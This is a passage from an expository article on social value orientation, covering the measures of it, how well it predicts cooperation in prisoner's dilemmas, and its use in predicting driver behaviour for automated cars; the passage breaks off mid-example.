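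The next table gives an example of each of four classes. In each option, the first number is the chooser's points and the second is the other person's.

| Option 1 | Option 2 | Own gain favours | Joint gain favours | Relative gain favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6, 3 | 4, 2 | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 1 |
| 1, 0 | 0, 3 | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 1 |
| 6, 6 | 5, 1 | Option 1 | Option 1 | Option 2 |
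| 5, 5 | 5, 1 | Neither | Option 1 | Option 2 |

The second row is the first display of the prisoner's dilemma from the start of this section. Choosing option 1 there could mean either individualism or competition. The third row separates these two motives, because only a competitor would give up a point to be 4 points ahead. In the first row, someone who chooses option 2 has either made a mistake or wants the other person to get less, even if that means getting less themselves.

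In a choice between two options, own gain cannot conflict with both joint gain and relative gain. A person's own points are half the sum of their joint gain and their relative gain, so an option that is better on both also gives them more points. With three options, each motive can lead to a different choice. In the first section's table of four ways to divide points, for example, A has the highest own gain, B the highest joint gain and D the highest relative gain.

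Messick and McClintock treated choice as probabilistic, with each motive having some chance of deciding a particular choice. Suppose own gain decides 50 per cent of choices, joint gain 30 per cent and relative gain 20 per cent. People should then choose option 2 in the second row 30 per cent of the time and in the third row 20 per cent of the time. A researcher who observed those two rates could work out all three probabilities, because they must add up to 100 per cent.

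The fourth row provides a test of this account because own gain does not favour either option there. If people acting on own gain choose at random, option 1 should get 55 per cent of choices, with 30 per cent coming from joint gain and 25 per cent from own gain. A very different rate would mean that the account is wrong or that people do not break ties at random. For example, someone who cares mainly about their own points may still prefer the other person to have 5 rather than 1.

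These probabilities could describe one person whose motives vary or a group of people with different but fixed motives. If half the members of a group always act for their own gain, the group's average is the same as if everyone did so half the time. A researcher needs many choices from each person to tell the difference.

Messick and McClintock also varied the scores that players could see. Players acted on relative gain more often when they could see the other player's running total as well as their own. Showing both totals does not change the payoffs, but it helps players notice who is ahead. A person's measured orientation may therefore depend partly on how the researcher presents the scores.

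### How partners change each other

In repeated play, a player's motives affect their partner's behaviour, which then affects what the player does next. Kelley and Stahelski (1970), in *Social interaction basis of cooperators' and competitors' beliefs about others*, used this to explain why competitive people might have a poor opinion of others. Drawing on earlier prisoner's dilemma experiments, they argued that cooperators come to behave like their partners. A cooperator paired with a competitor starts to defect, while the competitor goes on competing.

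Cooperators meet both people who cooperate and people who don't, and come to expect others to vary, while competitors see nearly everyone defect and come to expect everyone to compete. Psychologists call this the triangle hypothesis because, on a graph, the range of behavior a player expects from others narrows as the player becomes more competitive.

Suppose a competitor always defects and plays ten rounds with each of several partners. Half of the partners are also competitors and defect ten times. The other half are cooperators who play tit-for-tat, so they cooperate once and defect nine times. The competitor sees defection in 95 per cent of their partners' moves, although half of the partners were willing to cooperate throughout. The competitor would discover this only by paying attention to the first round and realising that their own moves had caused the cooperators' nine later defections.

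Alternatively, the expectation may come first, and an observer may mistake a player's caution for competitiveness. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter has to identify the player's motives in advance and then control what the partner does.

In their 1975 experiment, Kuhlman and Marshello first classified people as prosocial, individualist or competitive from their choices in decomposed games. The same people then played a prisoner's dilemma against a program that always cooperated, always defected or played tit-for-tat. The next table shows whether cooperating or defecting throughout ten rounds better serves each motive against these programs, using payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0. The player's points come first.

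| Program | Player always cooperates | Player always defects | Own gain favours | Joint gain favours | Relative gain favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperates | 30, 30 | 40, 0 | Defecting | Cooperating | Defecting |
| Always defects | 0, 40 | 10, 10 | Defecting | Cooperating | Defecting |
| Tit-for-tat | 30, 30 | 13, 9 | Cooperating | Cooperating | Defecting |

The players mostly behaved as their types suggested. Prosocials tended to cooperate with both the program that always cooperated and tit-for-tat. Individualists tended to cooperate only with tit-for-tat, where cooperating benefited them, and competitors tended to defect against all three programs. The exception was that prosocials stopped cooperating with the program that always defected, which is further evidence that they do not care only about the joint total.

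Kuhlman and Marshello measured the motives in a separate task, which answers Griffin's worry about inventing motives to fit choices already made. Their results also show that competitors do not defect only in self-defence. Competitors continued to defect against a partner who always cooperated, even after several rounds, when they had little reason to expect defection.

Differences in orientation may also explain some of the disagreement among experiments that averaged results across all participants. Colman cites several experiments in which tit-for-tat drew no more cooperation than a program that always cooperated. In other experiments, including most versions of Keiffer and Deutsch's, it drew more.

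Suppose 40 prosocials, 40 individualists and 20 competitors all follow the pattern above perfectly. Forty per cent of the group would cooperate with a program that always cooperates, and 80 per cent with tit-for-tat. Without the individualists, the two rates would be the same. Keiffer and Deutsch's instructions, which stressed making money, would also encourage people to behave like individualists. But this explanation cannot account for experiments in which tit-for-tat drew less cooperation.

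A partner's earlier behaviour also matters. Colman describes experiments with a "reformed sinner" program, which competes at first, then cooperates unconditionally and finally plays tit-for-tat. Players cooperated with it for many rounds. They did not sustain cooperation with a "lapsed saint", which cooperates unconditionally at first, then switches to tit-for-tat. Both programs end with the same strategy, so a player's orientation and the partner's current strategy are not always enough to predict what the player will do.

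### Do competitors expect everyone to compete?

Kuhlman and Marshello's results support one part of Kelley and Stahelski's account, since prosocials adapted to a partner who defected. But the triangle hypothesis divides people into cooperators and competitors, with no obvious place for individualists. An observer would probably call an individualist a cooperator after watching them play tit-for-tat and a competitor after watching them play a program that always cooperates.

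Later researchers also questioned the claim about expectations. Schlenker and Goldman (1978), in *Cooperators and Competitors in Conflict*, noted that some data seemed to contradict the model's basic predictions and that a different account, based on how people process information, could explain Kelley and Stahelski's findings. Bixenstine, Lowenfeld and Englehart (1981), in *Role enactment versus typology*, thought earlier tests had left the hypothesis in some doubt.

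A test with seventy female undergraduates suggests that Kelley and Stahelski's findings depend on how many options players have. The women took part in two conflict situations. In the one that resembled Kelley and Stahelski's, women who took a competitive approach expected their opponents to be more alike than cooperative women did, and they also dominated the cooperative women's behaviour. Neither effect appeared in the other situation, which allowed a wider range of responses.

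The usual prisoner's dilemma may exaggerate how much cooperators come to resemble competitors. A cooperator who wants to protect themselves or protest can only defect, which is also what a competitor does. If the cooperator had a milder response, the competitor might see that their motives differed.

Another explanation is that people assume others are like themselves, which would also make competitors expect competition. But it predicts that cooperators will mostly expect cooperation, whereas the triangle hypothesis predicts they will expect a mixture of cooperation and competition. To decide between the two, a researcher would have to ask people both what they expect from the average person and how much they think others vary.

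Dividing people into types also hides differences in how strongly they hold a preference. In the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0, a person who values the other's points at 40 per cent of their own should cooperate, and so should a person who values both equally. If cooperating meant giving up 2 points and still gave the other person 3, only the second should cooperate. To predict both choices, a researcher needs to know how much weight a person gives the other's outcome.

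## Measuring orientation as an angle

In *Toward a Model of Interpersonal Motivation in Experimental Games* (1973), Griesinger and Livingston used a single number to express how much weight a person gives to someone else's outcome. They plotted every way of dividing points between two people on a graph, with the chooser's points on the horizontal axis and the other person's on the vertical axis. A preference is then a direction on the graph. Individualists want to go as far right as they can, and altruists as far up. People who want the largest total want to go right and up equally, and competitors want to go right and down.

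The angle θ between this direction and the horizontal axis determines how much a person values each option:

value = cos θ × own points + sin θ × other's points

At 0° the two weights are 1 and 0, at 45° both are 0.71, and at −45° they are 0.71 and −0.71. Choices depend only on the ratio of the weights, which is tan θ. Someone who values the other player's points 40 per cent as much as their own therefore has an angle of 21.8°.

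Each choice narrows down a person's angle. Anyone above 18.4° should prefer 0 points for themselves and 3 for the other person over 1 for themselves and 0 for the other. Anyone above −11.3° should prefer 6 points each over 5 for themselves and 1 for the other. A person who chooses 1 and 0 in the first case and 6 each in the second must therefore be between −11.3° and 18.4°. The three motives that Messick and McClintock studied, own gain, joint gain and relative gain, correspond to 0°, 45° and −45°, with many other angles in between.

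The angle model also differs from Messick and McClintock's in its prediction about people with mixed motives. Messick and McClintock supposed that a single motive decides each choice, so such a person should help at the same rate when helping means giving up slightly more. In the angle model, people weigh their motives together and stop helping once the sacrifice passes a definite threshold.

### What the angle does to a prisoner's dilemma

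A player who cooperates with a cooperator instead of defecting gives up T − R points and leaves the other player R − S points better off. Cooperating is therefore the better move when

tan θ > (T − R) ÷ (R − S)

Against a defector, cooperating costs P − S points and gives the other player T − P more, so it is the better move when

tan θ > (P − S) ÷ (T − P)

The table shows these thresholds for several games, including some from earlier sections.

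| T, R, P, S | Cooperate with a cooperator above | Cooperate with a defector above | Best move between the thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 3, 1, 0 | 33.7° | 14.0° | The opposite of the other's |
| 4, 3, 2, 0 | 18.4° | 45.0° | The same as the other's |
| 1,000, 800, 350, 0 | 14.0° | 28.3° | The same as the other's |
| 4, 3, 1, 0 | 18.4° | 18.4° | No gap |
| 3, 2, 1, 0 | 26.6° | 26.6° | No gap |
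| 10, 1, −1, −10 | 39.3° | 39.3° | No gap |

In the first game, two players at 25° would each want to do the opposite of what the other does. A player who expects cooperation should defect, because they value defecting on a cooperator at 4.5 and mutual cooperation at 4.0. If they expect defection, they should cooperate, which they value at 2.1, compared with 1.3 for mutual defection. The best choice changes because cooperating with a defector means giving up only 1 point to give the other player 4, whereas cooperating with a cooperator means giving up 2 points to give them 3.

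The second game reverses this. A player who cooperates with a cooperator loses 1 point and gives the other player 3, while one who cooperates with a defector loses 2 and gives the other player 2. Two players at 30° would each want to match the other, so they could both cooperate or both defect. The same calculation works for other games with two players and two moves, such as Chicken and Stag Hunt.

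The thresholds coincide when T − R equals P − S, which is also the condition for presenting the game in decomposed form. In games that meet this condition, a player who follows the formula should make the same move whatever they expect the other player to do.

### The Ring Measure and the Triple Dominance Measure

Wim Liebrand turned the geometric model into a questionnaire in 1984. His Ring Measure places 24 evenly spaced allocations on a circle around zero and asks people to choose between neighbouring ones. Adding up the 24 chosen allocations gives an arrow whose direction is the person's angle and whose length shows how consistent they were. Because the allocations are 15° apart, a perfectly consistent person's angle can vary only in steps of 15°. Finer differences come from inconsistent choices or ties.

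The Triple Dominance Measure, which Van Lange and three colleagues published in 1997, sorts people into types. It has nine questions with three options each, such as 480 points for both people, 540 for self and 280 for the other, or 480 for self and 80 for the other. Anyone who makes at least six choices of one kind counts as a prosocial, an individualist or a competitor, and everyone else is unclassified. People who followed the angle formula exactly would count as prosocial above 16.7° and as competitors below −16.7°, so someone at 20° and someone at 60° would both count as prosocial.

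### The Slider Measure

*Measuring Social Value Orientation* (Murphy, Ackermann and Handgraaf, 2011) introduced a questionnaire that gives a more precise score with only six questions. Each question offers allocations along a straight line between two of four points, which represent the ideal altruist, prosocial, individualist and competitor. In the paper version, people choose one of nine positions on each line.

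Each pair in the table below gives the chooser's points, then the other person's. The last column shows the angle above which someone following the formula would prefer the end that is better for the other person.

| Item | Better end for the other | Worse end for the other | Switching angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85, 85 | 85, 15 | 0° |
| 2 | 100, 50 | 85, 15 | −23.2° |
| 3 | 50, 100 | 85, 85 | 66.8° |
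| 4 | 50, 100 | 85, 15 | 22.4° |
| 5 | 50, 100 | 100, 50 | 45° |
| 6 | 85, 85 | 100, 50 | 23.2° |

To score the answers, a researcher averages the points that the person gave themselves and the points they gave the other, subtracts 50 from each average, and calculates

score = arctan[(average for other − 50) ÷ (average for self − 50)]

The subtraction is needed because the four ideal points lie roughly on a circle around 50, 50.

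People who want only the most points for themselves give themselves an average of 92.5. They have no reason to prefer any option in item 1, because they get 85 whatever they choose. Depending on whether they give the other person 15 or 85 on that item, the other person's average is 44.2 or 55.8, and their own score is −7.8° or 7.8°. Similarly, people who want the largest combined total have no reason to prefer any option in item 5, because every option adds up to 150, so their scores can range from 37.1° to 52.9°.

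An ideal competitor scores −16.3° and an ideal altruist 61.4°. Murphy and colleagues put each boundary halfway between the closest scores of neighbouring ideal types, so competitors score below −12.04°, individualists between −12.04° and 22.45°, prosocials between 22.45° and 57.15°, and altruists above 57.15°. The boundaries look odd because the questions cover only part of the circle, mostly the part where both people do well.

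For the same reason, the score is not the angle θ in the formula, even though both are in degrees. Someone who follows the formula always prefers one end of a straight line of options to everything in between, unless all the options are equally good. Apart from ties, they can therefore get only seven different scores.

| Angle in the formula | Slider score | Type |
|---|---|---|
| Below −23.2° | −16.3° | Competitor |
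| −23.2° to 0° | −7.8° | Individualist |
| 0° to 22.4° | 7.8° | Individualist |
| 22.4° to 23.2° | 28.6° | Prosocial |
| 23.2° to 45° | 37.1° | Prosocial |
| 45° to 66.8° | 52.9° | Prosocial |
| Above 66.8° | 61.4° | Altruist |

This limits what a score can predict, even when people answer perfectly. Someone who scores 37.1° could have an angle of 25° or 40°. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, they should defect against a cooperator if their angle is 25° but cooperate if it is 40°. Someone who scores 7.8° counts as an individualist, but if their angle is 20°, they should cooperate in the game with payoffs of 4, 3, 1 and 0.

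The most common score in Murphy and colleagues' sample was 7.8°. People with this score generally took the most for themselves, but in item 1, where the choice didn't affect their own payoff, they gave the other person 85 points instead of 15. Many individualists therefore seem to be mildly generous, rather than wholly indifferent, when they give up nothing themselves.

Many real scores fall between the seven in the table because people often choose positions in the middle of a line. One possible reason is that they want equality. In item 4, a person who wants the smallest gap would choose 63 for themselves and 68 for the other, which is not the best option for anyone who follows the formula. Someone who always minimises the gap scores 37.5° and someone who wants the largest total can score 37.1°, so the score does not show which of the two goals a person has.

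Murphy and colleagues therefore added nine optional questions. In one, the options range from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other person to 70 for oneself and 100 for the other. The last option gives the largest total, while an equal split gives each person about 81. The researchers scored 79 prosocials on their answers, from 0 for always choosing equality to 1 for always choosing the largest total. They found both kinds of people and many in between.

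It is less clear which preference was more common. Murphy and colleagues report that 54 per cent were closer to equality, but this contradicts their median of 0.571, which would put more than half of the group closer to the largest total.

### Reliability and the usual mix of types

Murphy and colleagues gave 46 people the Slider Measure twice, a week apart. The correlation between the two sets of scores was .92, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one. For the Ring Measure, which 44 people took twice over two weeks, the correlation was .60. On the Slider Measure, 89 per cent of people were classified as the same type both times, compared with 68 per cent on the Ring Measure and 70 per cent on the Triple Dominance Measure.

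People also answered the Slider Measure more consistently than the Ring Measure. For 98 per cent of participants, the Slider Measure choices fitted a consistent ranking of the four ideal points, with no cycles such as preferring the first to the second, the second to the third and the third to the first. Only 55 per cent of the same people gave internally consistent answers to the Ring Measure. *Wherefore art thou competitors?* (Liu, Stivers and colleagues, 2024) reports more inconsistency in a much larger sample. About 10 per cent of its 8,021 participants, who were mostly students and came from 31 countries and regions, failed the Slider Measure's consistency check.

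*Comparing the Slider Measure of Social Value Orientation with Its Main Alternatives* also found that the Slider Measure was the most reliable of the three, with a longer interval between tests than in earlier studies. But it reports that the measure sorts random answers unevenly among the types. This happens because someone who chooses the middle of every line scores about 23°, just inside the prosocial range, and random answers tend to scatter around that score. Random answers will therefore often look prosocial or individualist and rarely competitive, so researchers who give the questionnaire to language models could mistake them for a real orientation.

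Prosocials are usually the largest group. Averaging across all three measures, Murphy and colleagues classified about 59 per cent of their participants as prosocial, 35 per cent as individualist and 3 per cent as competitive. With the Slider Measure, Liu and colleagues found 55.8, 41.6 and 2.7 per cent. The types are less distinct than separate labels make them seem. In Murphy and colleagues' sample, scores clustered in the individualist and prosocial ranges, but each cluster was skewed towards the other.

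### How well orientation predicts cooperation

In a separate experiment by Murphy and colleagues, 100 people answered the Slider Measure and then played one anonymous round of a prisoner's dilemma. Their scores correlated .24 with cooperation. With so few people, the true correlation could plausibly be from about .04 to .42.

Larger reviews give a better estimate of how strongly social value orientation correlates with cooperation. *Social Value Orientation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Balliet, Parks and Joireman, 2009) combined 82 studies and found an average correlation of .30. A later review, *Social Value Orientation, Expectations, and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas* (Pletzer, Balliet and colleagues, 2018), found a correlation of .32 from 39 results covering 5,521 people. The two reviews share some studies, so the second is only partly an independent check on the first.

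Suppose half of a group are prosocial and half cooperate. A correlation of .30 then means that 65 per cent of the prosocials cooperate and 35 per cent of the others do. Predicting each person's move from their type would be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Orientation accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in cooperation. A correlation of this size is useful for comparing groups, but it leaves a great deal of uncertainty about any one person.

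The strength of the relation also varies between experiments. Balliet and colleagues found a correlation of .39 when participants were not paid and .23 when they were. People may find it easier to act on their stated preferences when doing so costs them no money. If so, the lower figure is the better guide to behaviour when real money is at stake. However, Liu and colleagues doubt that payment matters so much, and cite a later, larger review that found no pronounced differences.

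Balliet and colleagues also found a slightly stronger relation in games where people give to others (.29) than in games where they take from a common supply (.22). The studies did not show that orientation matters more in one-shot games than in repeated ones. Balliet and colleagues had expected this difference, presumably because selfish players have reasons to cooperate when a game continues.

The later review *Personality and Prosocial Behavior* (Thielmann, Spadaro and Balliet, 2020) covers 770 studies of 51 personality traits in six economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma. The average correlations between traits and prosocial behaviour ranged from −.18 to .26, so an orientation that correlates .30 with cooperation is a fairly strong predictor by the standards of personality research.

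Measurement error accounts for some of the unexplained variation. Thielmann and colleagues report that people's behaviour in the same game correlates at about .70 to .80 across two occasions. If cooperation is measured with a reliability of .75 and orientation with the Slider Measure's .92, correcting for measurement error in both raises the correlation between them from .30 to .36. With the Ring Measure's reliability of .60, the corrected correlation is .45, which still means that orientation accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in cooperation.

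People are also less consistent from one game to another. Thielmann and colleagues put the correlation between behaviour in different games at about .40, so watching someone play one game would predict their cooperation in another only somewhat better than an orientation questionnaire does. A better questionnaire could not remove this limit, because people respond to features of each game that a general preference does not capture.

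### The part played by expectations

People's expectations of the other player predict cooperation much better than their orientation does. Pletzer and colleagues found a correlation of .63 between expecting cooperation and cooperating. In a group split in half as before, about 82 per cent of those who expected cooperation would cooperate, compared with about 18 per cent of the rest.

Expectations also correlate with orientation, at .21. Prosocials expect more cooperation than individualists and competitors do, and people who expect cooperation are more likely to cooperate. Pletzer and colleagues estimated that these differences in expectations account for .12 of the .32 correlation between orientation and cooperation. The other .20 remains among people with the same expectations.

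This estimate assumes that expectations influence cooperation, not the reverse. But people who have decided to defect may justify it by claiming they expected others to defect. In response, Pletzer and colleagues cite a review of 104 studies in which the correlation was equally strong whether researchers asked about expectations before or after the choice. This is some evidence against such excuses, but people asked about their expectations first may already have decided what to choose. An experiment that changes expectations directly would be a better test.

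The results also bear on the claim that competitors expect everyone to compete. Pletzer and colleagues found no reliable difference between the expectations of competitors and individualists, although there were too few competitors to rule out a moderate one. They left out older studies, including Kelley and Stahelski's, that identified people's orientations by asking what goal they would pursue in the game itself, which is very close to asking how they will play. Including such studies raised the estimated gap in expectations between prosocials and everyone else from 0.41 to 0.64 standard deviations.

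Pletzer and colleagues also found that expecting cooperation was strongly related to cooperating, with correlations of .68 for prosocials and .58 for individualists and competitors together. In the largest study in this comparison, which used a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, the correlation among the 172 individualists and competitors was .72. Pletzer and colleagues were testing an influential theory by Pruitt and Kimmel, which holds that people cooperate only if they both want mutual cooperation and expect the other player to cooperate. The result for individualists and competitors goes against this theory, which predicts that expectations should matter only to prosocials, because the other two groups would exploit a cooperative partner.

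The angle formula has trouble explaining this. Pletzer and colleagues recorded the ratio (R − P) ÷ (T − S) for 31 studies, and the most common value was one-third. A game has this ratio if each player can either keep a sum of money or give it to the other at twice its value, which gives payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. Both thresholds in that game are 26.6°, so a player with a fixed angle has no reason to care what the other will do. In the game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the formula even implies that some people should cooperate less when they expect the other player to cooperate.

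People may instead want equal outcomes, or feel obliged to return a favour. In Van Lange's experiment, most prosocials gave exactly as many chips as they had received, which supports either explanation. An angle can still summarise how generous someone is towards a stranger, but predicting their moves in a game also requires knowing what they expect and how they respond to fair or unfair treatment.

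### When two questionnaires disagree

Liu and colleagues compared the Slider Measure with the Triple Dominance Measure. The two measures assigned the same type to 69.6 per cent of the 6,672 people whom both could classify. Kappa was .46, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

| Type on the Slider Measure | Triple Dominance: prosocial | Triple Dominance: individualist | Triple Dominance: competitor |
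|---|---|---|---|
| Prosocial | 2,934 | 606 | 215 |
| Individualist | 647 | 1,546 | 532 |
| Competitor | 13 | 13 | 166 |

The disagreement is greatest for competitors. The Triple Dominance Measure identified 913 competitors, 13.7 per cent of the people it could classify, but the Slider Measure classified only 166 of them the same way. Liu and colleagues attribute this mainly to the questions. In items 3 to 6 of the Slider Measure, competitors and individualists have the same best option. Only items 1 and 2 let competitors show that they prefer a bigger lead over the other person to having more points or leaving that person better off.

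The people whom the Triple Dominance Measure classified as competitors differed clearly from individualists on items 1 and 2 but very little on the other four. Liu and colleagues add that the measure may overcount competitors because every question includes a competitive option, which could encourage people to think competitively.

Different cut-offs explain some of the remaining disagreement. Someone with an angle of 20° in the formula would be prosocial on the Triple Dominance Measure but an individualist on the Slider Measure. But 606 people were individualists on the Triple Dominance Measure and prosocial on the Slider Measure, and no fixed angle would produce their answers. Some may have answered carelessly. Others may like to compromise, which only the Slider Measure allows. Someone who compromised on every item by choosing the middle of the line would score just above the boundary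 for prosocials.

Competitors also behave differently enough for the choice of measure to matter. Liu and colleagues combined results from other social dilemma experiments and found that competitors cooperated 0.34 standard deviations less than individualists and 0.88 less than prosocials. In the researchers' own data, competitors were less considerate than individualists when choosing an item before someone else, and expected fewer people to return a lost wallet. But the Slider score predicted consideration and trust better than the types from either measure did, so a researcher interested in the whole range of people loses information by sorting them into types.

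Disagreement between the measures also varies by country. They gave the same type to 81 per cent of people in Switzerland but only 48 per cent in South Africa. The Triple Dominance Measure classified 31 per cent of people in South Africa as competitors, compared with 3.3 per cent in Sweden. A researcher who used the Slider Measure alone could therefore miss few competitors in one country and many in another.

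## Estimating the orientation of drivers for automated cars

An automated car waiting to turn left across traffic needs to predict whether the next oncoming driver will slow down to let it through. Knowing the driver's orientation would help, but the car cannot measure it with a questionnaire. Schwarting, Pierson and colleagues (2019), in *Social behavior for autonomous vehicles*, proposed estimating the orientation angle from the driver's movements during the encounter. Kuhlman and Marshello had measured people's motives in one task and predicted their behaviour in another, but an automated car has to estimate a driver's orientation and predict the driver's behaviour within the same few seconds of driving.

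### From an angle to a predicted movement

In Schwarting and colleagues' model, each driver's reward at each moment depends on factors such as delay, comfort, progress and distance from other cars. These rewards replace the points in the angle formula, so each driver values an outcome as a weighted sum of their own reward and the other driver's.

If braking lowers the oncoming driver's reward by 1 unit and raises the turning car's by 3, a driver with an angle above 18.4° should brake. This is the same calculation as in a decomposed game. But in traffic the rewards also depend on what the other car does, since braking helps neither driver if the other car doesn't turn.

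The model therefore treats the encounter as a game. Each driver chooses the accelerations and steering angles that will give them the most value over the next few seconds, given what the others do. At a four-way stop, the driver who arrives first could choose first and the others could respond. A highway merge often has no obvious leader, so Schwarting and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium among the drivers' trajectories.

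Schwarting and colleagues find the equilibrium by writing down the conditions that hold when each driver has made their best choice, and solving them all as a single problem. A computer could instead adjust each driver's plan in turn until nobody wants to change, but this might take too long in a moving car. The single problem is equivalent to the original only locally, so a driver might still gain from a manoeuvre very different from the one in the solution.

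To estimate a driver's angle, the program predicts a trajectory for each of several candidate angles and compares the predictions with the driver's movements. It might predict that an oncoming car will keep its speed if the driver's angle is 0° and brake if it is 45°. If the car slows down, 45° becomes more likely. The program then chooses the automated car's own angle, solves the game with the new estimates, applies the resulting control and starts again.

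Estimating a driver's orientation works only when different angles predict different movements. In a simulated merge, Schwarting and colleagues set the other driver's true angle to 80°. The estimate was inaccurate while the cars had little effect on each other, quickly approached 80° as the automated car neared the end of its lane, and drifted away again after the merge.

### Predictions for 92 highway merges

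Schwarting and colleagues tested their predictions on 92 merges from NGSIM, a collection of traffic recordings that includes some from US Highway 101. The table gives the mean squared error in predicted position, relative to a baseline in which each car plans alone and treats the others as obstacles that keep to their lanes.

| Model | Angle | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
| Each car plans alone | None | 1.000 |
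| Game | 0° for every driver | 0.947 |
| Game | Best constant angle for each encounter | 0.821 |
| Game | Updated during the encounter | 0.753 |

Schwarting and colleagues report a 25 per cent reduction in error relative to the baseline, but part of it comes from treating the merge as a game. Compared with the game in which every driver has an angle of 0°, updating the angles reduces the error by about 20 per cent. Both figures are for squared errors, so the typical error in distance falls by about 13 per cent from the baseline and 11 per cent from the game with angles of 0°.

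Part of the improvement may come from adjusting a quantity for each driver, whatever it represents. None of the four models adjusts a different quantity, such as how much a driver dislikes braking, so the comparison can't show that concern for others is the right quantity to adjust.

Zhao, Sun and Wang (2023), in *Measuring Sociality in Driving Interaction*, made a narrower comparison between their model and the same model without angle estimation. They used 613 encounters between left-turning and oncoming cars at an intersection in Shanghai. Estimating the angles reduced the average error in predicted position over the next 1.2 seconds by 9 per cent, and the error at the end of that period by 14.5 per cent.

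*SocialTraj* (Zhou, Peng and Ma, 2025) feeds the estimated angle into a diffusion model, a neural network that turns random noise into a plausible trajectory in many small steps. The paper reports that the model predicts better than existing methods on NGSIM and on HighD, another set of highway recordings, and that estimating the angles contributed to the improvement. But the network can learn to use the angle in whatever way improves its predictions, so its success is weaker evidence that drivers follow the angle formula.

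### How errors in the rewards affect the angle

Schwarting and colleagues learned their rewards from NGSIM by inverse reinforcement learning, which searches for rewards that would make the recorded driving close to the best possible. The test merges also come from NGSIM, so the results give little evidence of how well the rewards would work on other roads.

Errors in the rewards can also distort the estimated angle. In the earlier example, if a model counts braking as a loss of 1 for the driver and a gain of 3 for the other car, anyone who brakes must have an angle above 18.4°. But braking may also reduce the driver's own risk of a crash. If that benefit is worth 1.5 to them, braking makes them 0.5 better off, and they should brake at any angle above −9.5°. A model that leaves out this benefit could therefore make even a slightly competitive driver look generous.

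Getting the size of a reward wrong has a similar effect. If a driver weighs both people's rewards equally, but the model counts only half of the other person's, the best-fitting angle is 63.4° instead of 45°.

One remedy is to let drivers differ in their other preferences. *Decision-Making for Autonomous Vehicles with Interaction-Aware Behavioral Prediction and Social-Attention Neural Network* (2023) gives each driver personal weights for several objectives as well as an orientation. In one example, two highway drivers care only about control effort, roughly how much they brake or steer. The egoistic driver keeps a constant speed past a merging car, while the prosocial one may slow down or change lanes. A model with the same weights for everybody could misclassify a driver who strongly dislikes braking as selfish. However, the extra weights are hard to estimate from a few seconds of driving,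 because a driver who doesn't brake may either dislike braking or not care about the other car.

Zhao and colleagues object to dividing the rewards into one's own and the other driver's, because avoiding a collision benefits both. Their angle instead represents how a driver weighs their own progress against a shared reward for keeping the two cars apart. This avoids an arbitrary division, but a driver who wants to avoid a crash purely for their own sake will have a positive angle, so these angles are not comparable with those from the Slider Measure.

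To check how much their results depended on the rewards, Zhao and colleagues re-estimated the angles for one left turn with two altered sets of rewards. The trends stayed the same but the precision varied. This gives some support to their account of when a driver became more or less cooperative, but less support to the exact angles.

Tian, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *SocialDriveGen*, argue that a single angle also cannot distinguish selfish drivers from reckless ones, who care little about anyone's safety, including their own. Halving the weights on self and others leaves the angle unchanged. They therefore add a number for how much a driver values safety and comfort compared with completing a manoeuvre.

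They also argue that drivers cannot see each other's goals, so they can care only about each other's safety and comfort. This claim seems too strong for a merge, where everyone can see that a car is running out of lane.

### Does the angle describe the driver or the situation?

In one recorded merge, a highway driver left too little room for a merging car, and Schwarting and colleagues estimated the driver's orientation at close to 0°, or egoistic. Three seconds later the driver dropped back, and the estimate became more prosocial. Once the other car had merged, the driver closed the gap and the estimate returned to egoistic. By contrast, Slider Measure scores taken a week apart correlated at .92. A lasting preference would not normally change twice in a few seconds, so the estimate may mainly reflect whether the driver is making room.

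Schwarting and colleagues also found that merging drivers were more competitive than other drivers (p < 0.002). Someone who merges onto a highway soon becomes one of those other drivers, so the difference is more likely to come from the situation than from two kinds of people. A merging driver has to find a gap before the lane ends.

Zhao and colleagues found similar differences between drivers with and without the right of way. The next table gives their average angles, converted from radians.

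| What the left-turning driver did | Left-turning driver's angle | Oncoming driver's angle |
|---|---|---|
| Yielded | 10.9° | 1.1° |
| Went first, with a positive angle | 15.5° | 3.4° |
| Went first, with a negative angle | −19.5° | −1.7° |

Zhao and colleagues divided the drivers who went first by the sign of their angle, so the contrast between the last two rows is partly a result of the grouping. The drivers with negative angles also began with a larger predicted gap between the cars (3.51 seconds, compared with 2.77 seconds for those with positive angles), although this difference was statistically uncertain (p = 0.07). Some drivers may therefore turn assertively because they have room to do so safely. The final gaps when passing the oncoming cars did not differ reliably between the two groups.

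A driver who accepts a favour can look competitive. In one encounter, the oncoming driver had time to go first but kept slowing down, so the left-turning driver sped up. The model classed the turning driver as competitive, although accelerating was a reasonable way to accept the offer and get out of the way. When the gap became safe, the driver slowed down and the estimate moved towards cooperation.

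These results are good evidence that the situation affects the estimated angle, but they don't show that drivers have no lasting orientation. To separate the two, researchers would have to estimate angles for the same people in many encounters, preferably after giving them the Slider Measure. In the laboratory, behaviour in one game predicts behaviour in another only moderately well. If the same is true of driving, an angle estimated while someone merges would be of limited use in predicting how they turn left.

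This uncertainty may not matter for predicting the next few seconds, since a temporary willingness to yield is what the automated car has to detect. It matters more if engineers want to reuse the estimate later or describe how orientations vary across a population. Zhou and colleagues take a middle position. They assume that an orientation stays constant during a short interaction, but they update their estimate as they observe new movements.

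### Choosing the automated car's own angle

The automated car also needs its own angle. Schwarting and colleagues suggest that a user could set it, or that it could change with the situation and become more competitive during a merge. In their simulated left turn, two egoistic drivers kept going and an altruistic one slowed down, which let the automated car turn in the gap. No human drivers responded to the automated car in these tests, because the other drivers were either recorded or simulated.

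Other researchers have used reinforcement learning to train the car's behaviour. *RACE-SM* (2024) includes orientation angles between 0° and 90° in the reward for merging onto a highway. It also describes how Crosato and colleagues used orientation to vary how a car behaves towards pedestrians. *Socially-Aware Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes another learned policy, for intersections without traffic lights. A more prosocial car is not always better, though, and Zhao and colleagues mention the worry that people will learn to bully cars that always give way.

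Too much mutual concern can also leave both drivers worse off. Suppose two cars meet on a narrow road and need to move aside by a total of 1 metre. Each driver's penalty is the square of the distance they move plus the square of any shortfall from that total.

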